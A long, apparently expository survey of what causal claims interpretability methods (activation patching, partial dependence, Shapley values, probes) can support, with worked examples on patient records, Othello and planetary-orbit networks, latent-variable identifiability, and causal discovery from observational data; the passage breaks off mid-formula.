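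Their experiment used images of three handwritten digits. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. Each digit is coloured on a range from green to red. In the training images, large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish, so a rule based on the digits' shapes and a rule based on their colours gave every training image the same label.

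Standard image networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. Khanzadeh and colleagues then changed one digit at a time, so that colour and shape could conflict. The networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits, the same rate as the colour rule, so they had learned that rule. Both rules fit the training images equally well, so the choice must have come from the networks' own bias, presumably because colour is easier to detect than shape. If colour had determined the labels, these networks would have been right. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, disagreement with the shape-based labels fell to 3% as the number of images grew.

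In a separate experiment, Khanzadeh and colleagues measured how many interventions it takes to establish which rule a network follows. They start with every candidate description that fits the network's answers on 3,000 ordinary images. Their procedure finds the smallest edit on which the remaining candidates disagree, such as a slight change in one digit's colour, runs the edited image through the network, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong answer. It stops when no edit within a set size limit could make the remaining candidates differ by more than 0.05 in predicted probability, then certifies that all of them describe the network correctly within that limit.

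This took 13.6 edits per image on average, across 15 networks. Every certificate was correct when the true description was among the initial candidates, as it was for 96% of the images. When it was absent, the procedure could still issue a certificate with no sign of error. Three further networks had an extra pathway that none of the candidates included. In tests that also set one of their internal units directly, with the highest cost limit, 97% of the runs ended in an invalid certificate. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about what that unit did, so no disagreement among them led the procedure to test it. Twenty additional random edits exposed 69% of these invalid certificates.

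Even a valid certificate describes only the network. It can show that a network relies on colour, but to find out whether colour or shape determines the labels in the world, someone would have to recolour a digit and get a new label from the original source.

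## Editing a model and intervening in the world

Recolouring a digit and recording the network's new answer is an intervention on the network. Like any edit to a model's inputs or internals, it does not change the process that produced the labels. Zhao and Hastie (2019) give a small example in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Suppose hours of study determine a student's grade, and a teacher trains a model on many students to estimate the hours from the grade. Raising the grade in the model's input raises its estimate of the hours, but giving a real student a few extra points does not change how long she studied.

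Researchers who look inside networks use the word "causal" for at least three claims, which need different evidence:

- A component of the network affects the network's output.
- The network represents one thing as causing another.
- One thing causes another in the world.

Only the claim about output is true of the teacher's model. Changing the grade input changes the model's estimate, but nothing in the model marks grades as a cause of studying, and in the world they are not one.

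### Patching and ablation

The standard tool for testing what a component does is activation patching, which takes three runs of the network. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, describe the version they use:

1. In the clean run, the network processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and the researcher records its activations.
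2. In the corrupted run, it processes a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the value from the clean run.

If the answer moves back towards "Paris", that activation affects the output. Aswal and colleagues score the effect as

1 − D_patched / D_corrupted,

where D measures how far a run's output is from the clean run's. A score of 1 means the patch restored the clean output completely, and 0 means it did nothing. Ablation is cruder. The researcher sets an activation to zero or to its average value and watches what gets worse.

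Editing a model is an experiment, since the researcher sets a variable from outside, but that variable belongs to the network. Suppose a network predicts recovery from treatment alone and was trained on patient records in which doctors mostly treated severe cases. It predicts 58% recovery for treated patients and 72% for untreated ones. If a researcher patches the activation that carries the treatment input, replacing its value in a treated patient's run with the value from an untreated patient's run, the prediction rises from 58% to 72%. The patch reproduces the full difference between the two predictions, a perfect score of 1. This correctly shows how the network uses the treatment input, but a doctor who withheld the treatment would lower the actual recovery rate by ten points.

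The patch also does not show that the network represents treatment as a cause. The network produces one number for each input and cannot distinguish treatment that doctors chose as usual from treatment that somebody imposed, so it cannot represent 58% and 70% as answers to two different questions. A system that can be given both questions, as Richens and Everitt's agents could, might represent something as a cause, but it could be wrong. For example, a language model trained on enough old medical books could represent bad air as the cause of malaria, and careful patching might establish that it does.

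### What changing an input computes

Edits to a model's inputs can sometimes answer a question about the world, and the conditions are exact. Let g(x, c) be a model that approximates E[Y | X = x, C = c], the average outcome among cases with those inputs. Set X to x for every case in the data, leave the other inputs C as they are, and average the predictions:

PD(x) = Σ_c g(x, c) × P(C = c).

Jerome Friedman introduced this quantity, the partial dependence of g on X, in 2001 to plot what an opaque model does. Zhao and Hastie point out that it has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment. So if g is accurate, the partial dependence equals E[Y | do(X = x)] whenever C satisfies the back-door condition, which requires, among other things, that C contain no effects of X. When C fails the condition, the computation is the same, but Zhao and Hastie say the plot has no clear causal interpretation.

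Much depends on the choice of inputs, as the patient example shows. In those records, treating everyone gives 70% recovery and treating no one gives 60%. Suppose the treatment works entirely by breaking the patient's fever, and the fever breaks in 75% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones. If severe cases recover 60% of the time when the fever breaks and 20% when it does not, and mild cases recover 100% of the time when it breaks and 60% when it does not, all the earlier recovery rates stay the same.

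| Inputs besides treatment | PD, everyone treated | PD, no one treated | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 72% | 0.223 |
| Severity | 70% | 60% | 0.197 |
| Severity and fever | 65% | 65% | 0.162 |

As before, leaving out severity reverses the sign of the treatment's apparent effect. Adding fever gives the most accurate predictions, but the treatment then seems to do nothing, because it adds no information once the model has the fever reading. A developer who chose inputs by predictive accuracy would choose the model that includes fever.

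The zero in the last row is the treatment's natural direct effect on the prediction, which is its effect when the fever stays as it was before anyone changed the treatment. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects. It also proposes a plot of the total effect, in which the other inputs change along with the one that the researcher sets. For the patients, that plot would recover 70% and 60%, but drawing it requires knowing that treatment acts on fever and how strongly.

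Zhao and Hastie give a real example of this, using house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In the raw data, prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres. In a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the predicted price falls when only the distance increases, but it falls by much only for houses very close to the city. They attribute the difference to variables such as crime, which lowers prices in central districts. Buyers will pay for a shorter journey between otherwise equal areas, but moving a house inwards would also change its neighbourhood. Both readings rest on assumptions about which variables affect which, and Zhao and Hastie say these are their own subjective judgement. For a causal interpretation, they ask for a good predictive model, domain knowledge in the form of a causal diagram, and a suitable plot. Even then, they would treat the result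 as a hypothesis for a more careful study.

### Coefficients and the Table 2 fallacy

Reading even one variable's effect off a model takes care, and a single model usually can't give the effects of all its variables. Medical papers tend to print a regression's adjusted coefficients together in their second table, and in 2013 Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the name "Table 2 fallacy" for interpreting each coefficient as the effect of its variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model applies the same adjustments to every variable, but the right adjustments for one variable may be wrong for another, because a confounder of one can be a consequence of the other.

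A linear regression of recovery on treatment and severity fits the patient records exactly:

recovery rate = 80% + 10 points if treated − 40 points if severe.

Comparing the 10 with the 40 means comparing the total effect of treatment with only the direct effect of severity. Severe patients are 60 percentage points more likely to get treatment, and treatment adds 10 points, so it offsets 6 of the 40 points. Overall, severity lowers the rate by 34 points, which matches the raw rates of 48% for severe and 82% for mild cases. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the example of a model built to estimate how starting chemotherapy changes the risk of blood clots. The model's other coefficients cannot be read this way except under extremely restrictive conditions, and estimating the effect of another variable generally requires another model.

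### True to the model or true to the data

Neural networks have no coefficient for each input, so researchers compute feature attributions, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Many use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff fairly. The researcher reveals a case's inputs one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes when each one appears, and averages over every possible order. For input i,

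φ_i = (1/M!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)],

where M is the number of inputs, R runs over the orders, S_R is the set of inputs revealed before i, and v is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known.

The scores then depend on how v fills in the unknown inputs. The observational version draws them from cases that share the known inputs, while the interventional version draws them from the whole population, ignoring any correlation with the known inputs. For a severely ill, treated patient, the regression above predicts 50%, against an average of 65%. The interventional version gives treatment a score of +5 points and severity −20, while the observational version gives −2.5 and −12.5. Both pairs add up to the 15-point difference, but only the interventional version gives treatment a positive score. The observational score for treatment is negative because treated patients are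 more likely to be severely ill.

The interventional version does not in general give the causal effect. It agrees with the true effect here only because severity is among the inputs. Applied to the network whose only input is treatment, it gives treated patients −7 points. The "do" in its definition means setting the inputs of a function, just as a patch sets an activation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from a lending site to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the top-ranked features to their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the observational one. An applicant refused by this model wants to know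 which changes would lower that prediction, but the test did not measure whether anyone repaid.

In their other test, on biological discovery, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational attributions recovered more of the 40 true genes because they spread credit across the group. Chen and colleagues conclude that a biologist choosing genes for further testing should prefer them, which seems right for drawing up a shortlist. But only genes in the data caused the simulated response, so any gene that correlated with it was either a cause or correlated with one. In real patients, the state of the tumour might affect both a gene's activity and the response,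 and neither kind of attribution would reveal this.

Researchers still disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every use, while Kjersti Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional one for risk management because the interventional version evaluates models on combinations of inputs that never occur. It also notes that drawing causal conclusions from interventional values assumes that someone could change each feature independently of the rest. A doctor, for example, cannot change a treatment independently of the fever it lowers.

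### What such methods can estimate

Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, take a more constructive line. They think that searching a network's individual weights or units for counterparts in the world is close to hopeless, because training does not force any single element to stand for anything. The model as a whole, however, approximates something definite. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates E[Y | X], so it can be used to estimate any property of the data that follows from E[Y | X] together with the distribution of the inputs. They call a method that does this a property descriptor, and set out four steps:

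1. State the scientific question as a statistical quantity.
2. Show that an ideal model, plus knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, would determine that quantity.
3. Estimate it with the real model and real data.
4. Work out the uncertainty, from the model's imperfection as well as from the limited data.

In their example, they estimate the mathematics grade to expect from a pupil with a given grade in Portuguese. They trained a network on all the recorded features of a group of pupils, and its squared error was 8.9, against 12.4 for a linear model with the same inputs. Averaging the network's predictions over pupils who share a Portuguese grade estimates the expected mathematics grade. This estimate rises with the Portuguese grade between about 8 and 17 out of 20. Outside that range there are few pupils and the confidence bands become very wide, and most of the uncertainty comes from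 the model.

This average differs from partial dependence because it includes only pupils who actually have the grade. For the patient model with severity among its inputs, it would give 58% and 72%, the rates in the records, whereas partial dependence gives 70% and 60%. Freiesleben and colleagues intend to estimate an association, and they state that their descriptors do not in general support causal conclusions. They allow exceptions, including the back-door case and models trained on both interventional and observational data.

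They also question their own proposal, asking why anyone should use a model when the same average could be computed directly from the data. One answer is that scientists may lack access to the data, or the computing power to use them, as with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. This is also the strongest argument for the microscope proposal, but a scientist without the data cannot easily check how well the model approximates them or which cases the data left out.

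### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's three levels to research on the internal workings of language models. They argue that researchers often collect evidence at one level and describe it in the language of a higher one.

| What the researcher did | What the result supports | A common stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a simple classifier (a probe) to detect sentiment from a layer's activations | Sentiment can be decoded from this layer | The model represents sentiment here |
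| Patched or ablated some components | Changing them changes behaviour on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism |
| Added a direction to the activations and got more refusals | The direction can be used to control refusal | The model has a refusal variable |

Information that a probe can decode from a model may matter little to the model's output. A probe can read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information that such probes rely on barely affected how well BERT predicted words. Patching has a different weakness, since a component that is sufficient for a behaviour may not be necessary for it if other components can produce the same change. A claim about a single case, for instance that the model would have refused this prompt had one activation been different, also requires specifying what stays fixed.

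To see how common the mismatch is, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of each method with the level of the wording. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could carry a stronger causal reading than the method supports. This figure is uncertain, partly because language models did the classification, and their agreement on the level of the wording was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect). A claim that a model "may encode" something also counted the same as a claim that it does. Treating some conventional phrases as harmless lowers the share to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

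A patching experiment intervenes only on the network, so even a perfectly executed one gives someone studying pneumonia only observational evidence about patients.

### The case for correlational analysis

Some researchers think the field already relies too heavily on interventions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that geneticists learn a great deal from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers, and that precise interventions can also mislead. For example, editing a gene with CRISPR can activate the tumour suppressor p53, so the cells that survive the experiment tend to be those in which p53 works badly.

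Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Two rules always gave the same answer on the training strings. One checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and the other checks that the brackets nest properly. The string ")(" passes the first check and fails the second, and strings like it appeared only in the final test. Nearly all the networks classified strings like those in training perfectly, but they gave different answers on the new ones. Some attention heads, the units that set how much the network draws on each position, tracked where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Networks with heads that did this on the familiar kind of string usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones.

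When the researchers ablated these heads, they found that some worked against the nesting rule. The heads were still a good sign of which rule a network would follow. Ablation was a poor guide, since its effects on ordinary strings correlated only weakly with its effects on the new ones. A reliable sign of how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs is useful for judging its domain of validity, whatever produces that sign.

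Aswal and colleagues show how researchers can mistake a pattern inside a model for an explanation of its behavior. They studied language models that reason in internal vectors instead of written steps. Earlier work on one of these models, Coconut, had found patterns resembling a search through several possible paths and attributed them to the way the model feeds each vector back into itself. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that lacked this feedback but had the same training schedule. Removing the vectors barely changed Coconut's accuracy on the task where the pattern appeared (98.0% with them, 97.8% without). On arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the vectors matter for some tasks, but the search pattern did not indicate which.

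The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues claim only that a pattern forecasts behaviour, and they could test the forecast by observing how 270 networks behaved on the new strings. A scientist who finds an interesting pattern in a single large model has no such population to test it on.

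## Whether a model's internal features are the causes at work

A network trained on patients' test results might develop an internal feature that tracks how ill each patient is, even if nobody recorded severity. That feature would be useful, but it could not by itself show whether the illness led to the treatment or resulted from it. The earlier table of recovery rates left the same question open. A network can identify the right variables without identifying which ones cause which.

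Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, separate the two in networks that predict how an environment responds to actions. Let r(s) be the network's internal representation of the true state s, f the true rule that gives the next state after an action a, and f̂ the rule the network has learned. They call the network faithful if r keeps all the information about the state and

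f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)),

so that predicting inside the network gives the same result as letting the world move on and then encoding it. In one test, on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole, they kept the representation perfect and added noise only to the rule for the next state. A probe still recovered the state perfectly, while the controller's performance fell.

They also tested three published systems. Probes read positions from these networks fairly accurately and velocities less accurately. Yet when the systems learned the cart task from images, their forecasts drifted from the true motion within 0.6 seconds. Two of the systems could solve their tasks despite forecasting badly, so good performance doesn't prove that a model has the right causal arrows either.

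### Hidden factors and rotations

Training on observations alone may not recover the variables either. Suppose that soil moisture M and acidity A determine how a plant's leaves look in a photograph, and that they are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two mixtures:

U = (M + A)/√2 and V = (M − A)/√2.

Each mixture also has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (Var M − Var A)/2 = 0. For mixtures of Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so U and V have the same joint distribution as M and A. Since M = (U + V)/√2 and A = (U − V)/√2, some other function turns U and V into the same photographs. Any other rotation would work too. A network with features U and V would therefore model the photographs perfectly, but watering the soil, which raises M by one unit, would raise both features by 0.71.

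*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that the problem does not arise when the factors are not Gaussian and mix linearly. For example, if M and A are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their scatter plot fills a square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of U forces V to be near zero, so U and V are no longer independent.

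This remedy fails when the mixing can be any smooth function, because a function can reshape each factor into a Gaussian, rotate the Gaussians, and reshape the results back, which produces a rival model. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that recovering the separate factors without supervision is impossible unless the method makes assumptions about both the models and the data. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that this is because every true factor affects every factor of the rival model.

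Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that knowing hidden factors are independent is not, in general, enough to identify them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) restates their construction, which takes any two observed variables and builds a new one that is independent of the first. With children's heights and weights, the new variable could be each child's weight percentile among children of the same height. Height and this percentile are independent and together determine both measurements, so they could be the two hidden factors. But so could weight and each child's height percentile among children of the same weight.

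### What makes hidden variables identifiable

Interventions can distinguish between the two descriptions. If someone waters half the plots, the change in the photographs can be described as a shift in M alone or as a shift in both U and V. If we assume that watering acts on one factor, that factor must be M. Interventions can also show the direction of causation between factors. If watering washes acid out of the soil, it shifts both moisture and acidity, whereas adding lime shifts only acidity, so the causal arrow runs from moisture to acidity.

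Chandler Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the model when the mixing and the causal relations are all linear. If any variable lacks an intervention, different models fit the data equally well. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves a related result for environments, which are settings where one fixed set of mechanisms generated the data. If there are at least as many environments as hidden variables and the paper's other assumptions hold, the data determine the variables and their causal graph up to a limited ambiguity. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) extends the theory to mixing functions of unknown form.

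Recovery never returns the original variables exactly. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the best case as a match up to relabelling and rescaling, so moisture might appear as the network's seventh coordinate, on a stretched scale. In a weaker case, the method recovers only blocks of variables, so moisture and acidity might stay mixed with each other but separate from everything else. Many of these proofs assume unlimited data, and *Beyond identifiability* (2026) addresses the harder problem of few environments and finite samples.

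Time order helps identify the true factors if they change at different speeds. Suppose moisture on one day has a correlation of 0.9 with moisture the next day, and acidity 0.1. Then U on one day has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with V on the next, while moisture and acidity remain uncorrelated, so only the true pair is independent across days. If both factors changed at the same speed, U and V would also be uncorrelated across days, and this comparison could not distinguish the two pairs. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes two methods that use time structure to recover independent factors even after nonlinear mixing.

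Sparsity is the assumption that each factor affects only a few of the observed variables. If moisture affects only the leaves' shape and acidity only their colour, a model built on U and V needs both factors to explain either trait, so preferring the model with fewer connections selects M and A. Gemma Moran and colleagues used sparsity this way in 2022. The result depends on the assumption, and many real causes affect nearly every measured variable.

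These guarantees cover methods designed to exploit the extra information. They don't apply to an ordinary network trained on pooled photographs with no record of which plots somebody watered. A probe doesn't solve the problem, because training one to find moisture requires moisture measurements from some plots. It can confirm that a network encodes a variable researchers already know about, but discovering a new one is much harder.

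### Reading and editing a game board

The best-known evidence that a network can represent a hidden state comes from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games to predict the next move from only the list of squares played so far. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The network had not just memorized games, because a version trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, did almost as well (0.02%).

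They then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. The best probe gave the wrong state for a square 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

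Li and colleagues' accurate probes were nonlinear, and linear ones did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this to how the discs were labelled. When they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by colour, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Both labellings describe the same board, but even here the network's variables were not the ones people had expected. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board by adding a vector. Late in the game, however, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it apparently had some other way of finding them.

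Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later extended the result to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral. They report that the models learned the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

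Othello is an easy case. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the moves and the fixed rules together determine the board, so the "hidden" state is a function of the network's input and no unrecorded cause can interfere. The 20 million games consisted of random legal moves, so no player's strategy could act as a confounder. The researchers also knew the rules, so they could work out the correct answer for every edited board.

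### The orbit experiment

Planetary motion is a harder test, because the quantities that explain it, mass and force, are not among the recorded positions. Kepler's ellipses predicted where planets would be, and Newton's law of gravitation later explained why. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

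In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded positions every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

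They then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to predict the force on planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits, to find the law that the network's force predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, one of which, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), does not include distance. A simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

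Their main test, the inductive bias probe, measures how a network generalises from a few examples:

1. Make a small dataset whose outputs are a simple function of the true state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on it and record the copy's predictions for new inputs. Repeat this with 100 datasets.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate the average squared difference between the two predictions across the copies.
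4. Do the same with an "oracle" that receives the true state, and compare.

The network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different Newtonian states and different predictions for orbits with similar states. If it organised orbits by Newtonian state, pairs that get similar predictions from the oracle would also get similar predictions from the network.

Vafa and colleagues ran a version of the test on Othello. A transformer trained on games was no more consistent across move sequences that lead to the same board than an untrained one (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect). When they fine-tuned another type of network to output the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The network had learned only the part of the board it needed to predict legal moves.

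### Objections to the orbit test

The recorded positions may not contain enough information to determine the force. When the star barely moves, a planet's mass does not affect its path, because a heavier planet feels proportionally more force and accelerates at the same rate. The force does depend on that mass, so no network could calculate it from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, both of which move visibly, and the recovered law was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ).

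Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment and trained a linear probe on the network's frozen activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. The fine-tuning data had only one star mass, and training on them weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to know more than it does. On simulated supernovae, which their networks predicted badly, fine-tuning cut the error in estimating energy from 140% to 18%, evidently because the network learned the task from scratch.

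This is good evidence that the network encoded more about force than Vafa and colleagues' results suggested, but it does not show that the network uses the force to predict orbits. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that a probe can score highly even when the variable accounts for only a small share of the variation in the activations. A stricter test would be to edit the encoded force, as in the Othello board experiment, and check whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained similar planetary networks with extra physical objectives. Learning to predict angular momentum improved the networks' forecasts, but in general a better readout of a physical quantity did not necessarily bring better long-range forecasts.

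Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the original network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which symbols meant neighbouring places, and it had learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, and with two positions the reverse was true. The network with the longer history also predicted better, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's description. The researchers obtained Newton's by limiting the input to two positions, which built in the knowledge that the next position depends only on the last two.

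Even the two-position network had learned the force for only one stellar mass, because every orbit in its training data had the same central mass. If someone halved the star's mass while a planet was on a circular orbit, the planet would escape along a parabola, by Newton's law. The network would still predict a circle, because two positions give a planet's velocity but not its star's mass.

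## Signs of causal direction in observational data

Some causal graphs produce patterns in observational data that other graphs cannot, so an accurate model of the data may contain evidence about cause and effect. With three or more variables, the evidence comes from conditional independence, which means two variables are unrelated among cases that share the same value of a third.

Take a chain A → B → C. It gives the three variables the joint distribution

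P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b).

Since P(a) × P(b | a) and P(b) × P(a | b) both equal P(a, b), the same distribution is also

P(b) × P(a | b) × P(c | b),

which is what a fork A ← B → C produces. The reversed chain can produce it too. No test of independence can therefore tell these three graphs apart. Such a test can pick out a collider, A → B ← C, because only there are A and C unrelated until someone holds B fixed.

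Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed that two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked. Conditional independence can therefore narrow the possible graphs to one class at best.

Patterns of association are sometimes enough to show which of two variables affects the other. Suppose hospital records show that asthma and low blood pressure are unrelated, that both are associated with intensive care, and that asthma is associated with the size of the bill, but not among patients who had the same care. Then care affects the bill. If the bill affected care, care would be a common effect of asthma and the bill, and asthma and the bill would be unrelated in the records as a whole. The PC algorithm,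 which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, applies this kind of reasoning to every variable in a dataset.

PC assumes that the records include every common cause. In the hospital example, the arrow from care to the bill would still be justified if a common cause were missing, but the arrow from asthma to care would not. An unrecorded trait that made people both asthmatic and likely to need intensive care would produce the same independences.

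The reasoning also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from a coincidence. If a drug raised the recovery rate by ten points by lowering fever and reduced it by ten through a side effect, the records would look as if the drug did nothing. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a limited sample, effects that nearly cancel look the same as no effect. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) found that neural networks built to discover causal graphs did badly even on large simulated datasets that met all the theoretical assumptions. Their performance correlated with how well the data satisfied a stricter form of faithfulness, which requires every dependence to exceed some minimum strength.

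### Independent mechanisms

With only two variables, there is no third to hold fixed, and X → Y and Y → X belong to the same equivalence class. Telling them apart takes interventions or further assumptions (*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, 2025). Most proposals start from the principle of independent mechanisms. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) states it as the assumption that the way the cause produces the effect, P(effect | cause), contains no information about the distribution of the cause, P(cause).

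*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) introduces the problem with the altitudes and temperatures of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, and air cools with height in the same way wherever meteorologists build their stations, so the distribution of altitudes contains no information about the cooling. This independence usually fails in the other direction. The distribution of temperatures and the distribution of altitudes at a given temperature both depend on where the stations stand and on how air cools, so each contains information about the other.

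Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf made this exact in 2010 using Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a cause C and effect E, up to a constant,

K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C | E)).

Describing the cause and then the mechanism takes no more space than describing the effect and then the inverse mechanism. Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest description, is not computable in general, so practical methods replace it with a measure that is.

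The principle can fail when whoever sets the cause knows how the effect will respond. If doctors choose doses according to how patients react, the distribution of doses carries information about the drug's effect. Evolution might similarly adapt the level of a signal in a cell to the machinery that responds to it.

### Additive noise

In one case, X is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, an independent noise term N has the same distribution, and Y = X + N. In a second case, Y is still X + N, but X and N are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

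| Observed Y | X, if X and N are uniform | X, if X and N are Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anywhere from −1 to 1 | mean 0, variance 0.5 |
| 1 | anywhere from 0 to 1 | mean 0.5, variance 0.5 |
| 2 | exactly 1 | mean 1, variance 0.5 |

If Y were the cause in the uniform data, we would have X = g(Y) + M, where M is noise independent of Y. But M would have to vary over a range of 2 when Y is 0 and not vary at all when Y is 2, which is impossible if M is independent of Y. So if one variable causes the other and the noise is independent and additive, X must be the cause.

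Ordinary regression would miss this, because the best prediction of X from Y is Y/2 and its errors have zero correlation with Y. Only the spread of the errors depends on Y, so the method has to test for independence, not just correlation.

When the variables are Gaussian, the data contain no sign of causal direction. X = Y/2 + M fits perfectly, where M is independent of Y and has a variance of 0.5. Once X and Y are on the same scale, they are interchangeable, and no analysis of the records could show which came first. The same property of Gaussian variables made the mixtures of soil moisture and acidity indistinguishable from the originals. The coin records also contain no sign of direction, because a 10% copying error fits equally well either way.

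Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that the direction of a linear causal relationship can be identified from observational data when the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2009 that the direction of a nonlinear relationship can also be identified, even with Gaussian noise, apart from rare special cases. For example, suppose Y = X² plus a little noise. When Y is near 4, X is near either 2 or −2, but when Y is near 0, X forms a single cluster. So if we model the reverse direction, with X as a function of Y plus noise, the noise is not independent of Y.

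Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X and calculate the errors.
2. Measure how strongly the errors depend on X.
3. Repeat both steps with X and Y exchanged.
4. Choose the direction in which the errors depend less on the input.

Mooij and colleagues proved that, given enough data, a version of the additive-noise method finds the right causal direction if an additive-noise model fits in only one direction. The proof does not cover cases with hidden common causes, selection effects or feedback.

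Additivity does a lot of work here. If any mechanism is possible, the uniform data have a perfect explanation with Y as the cause:

X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2) × M,

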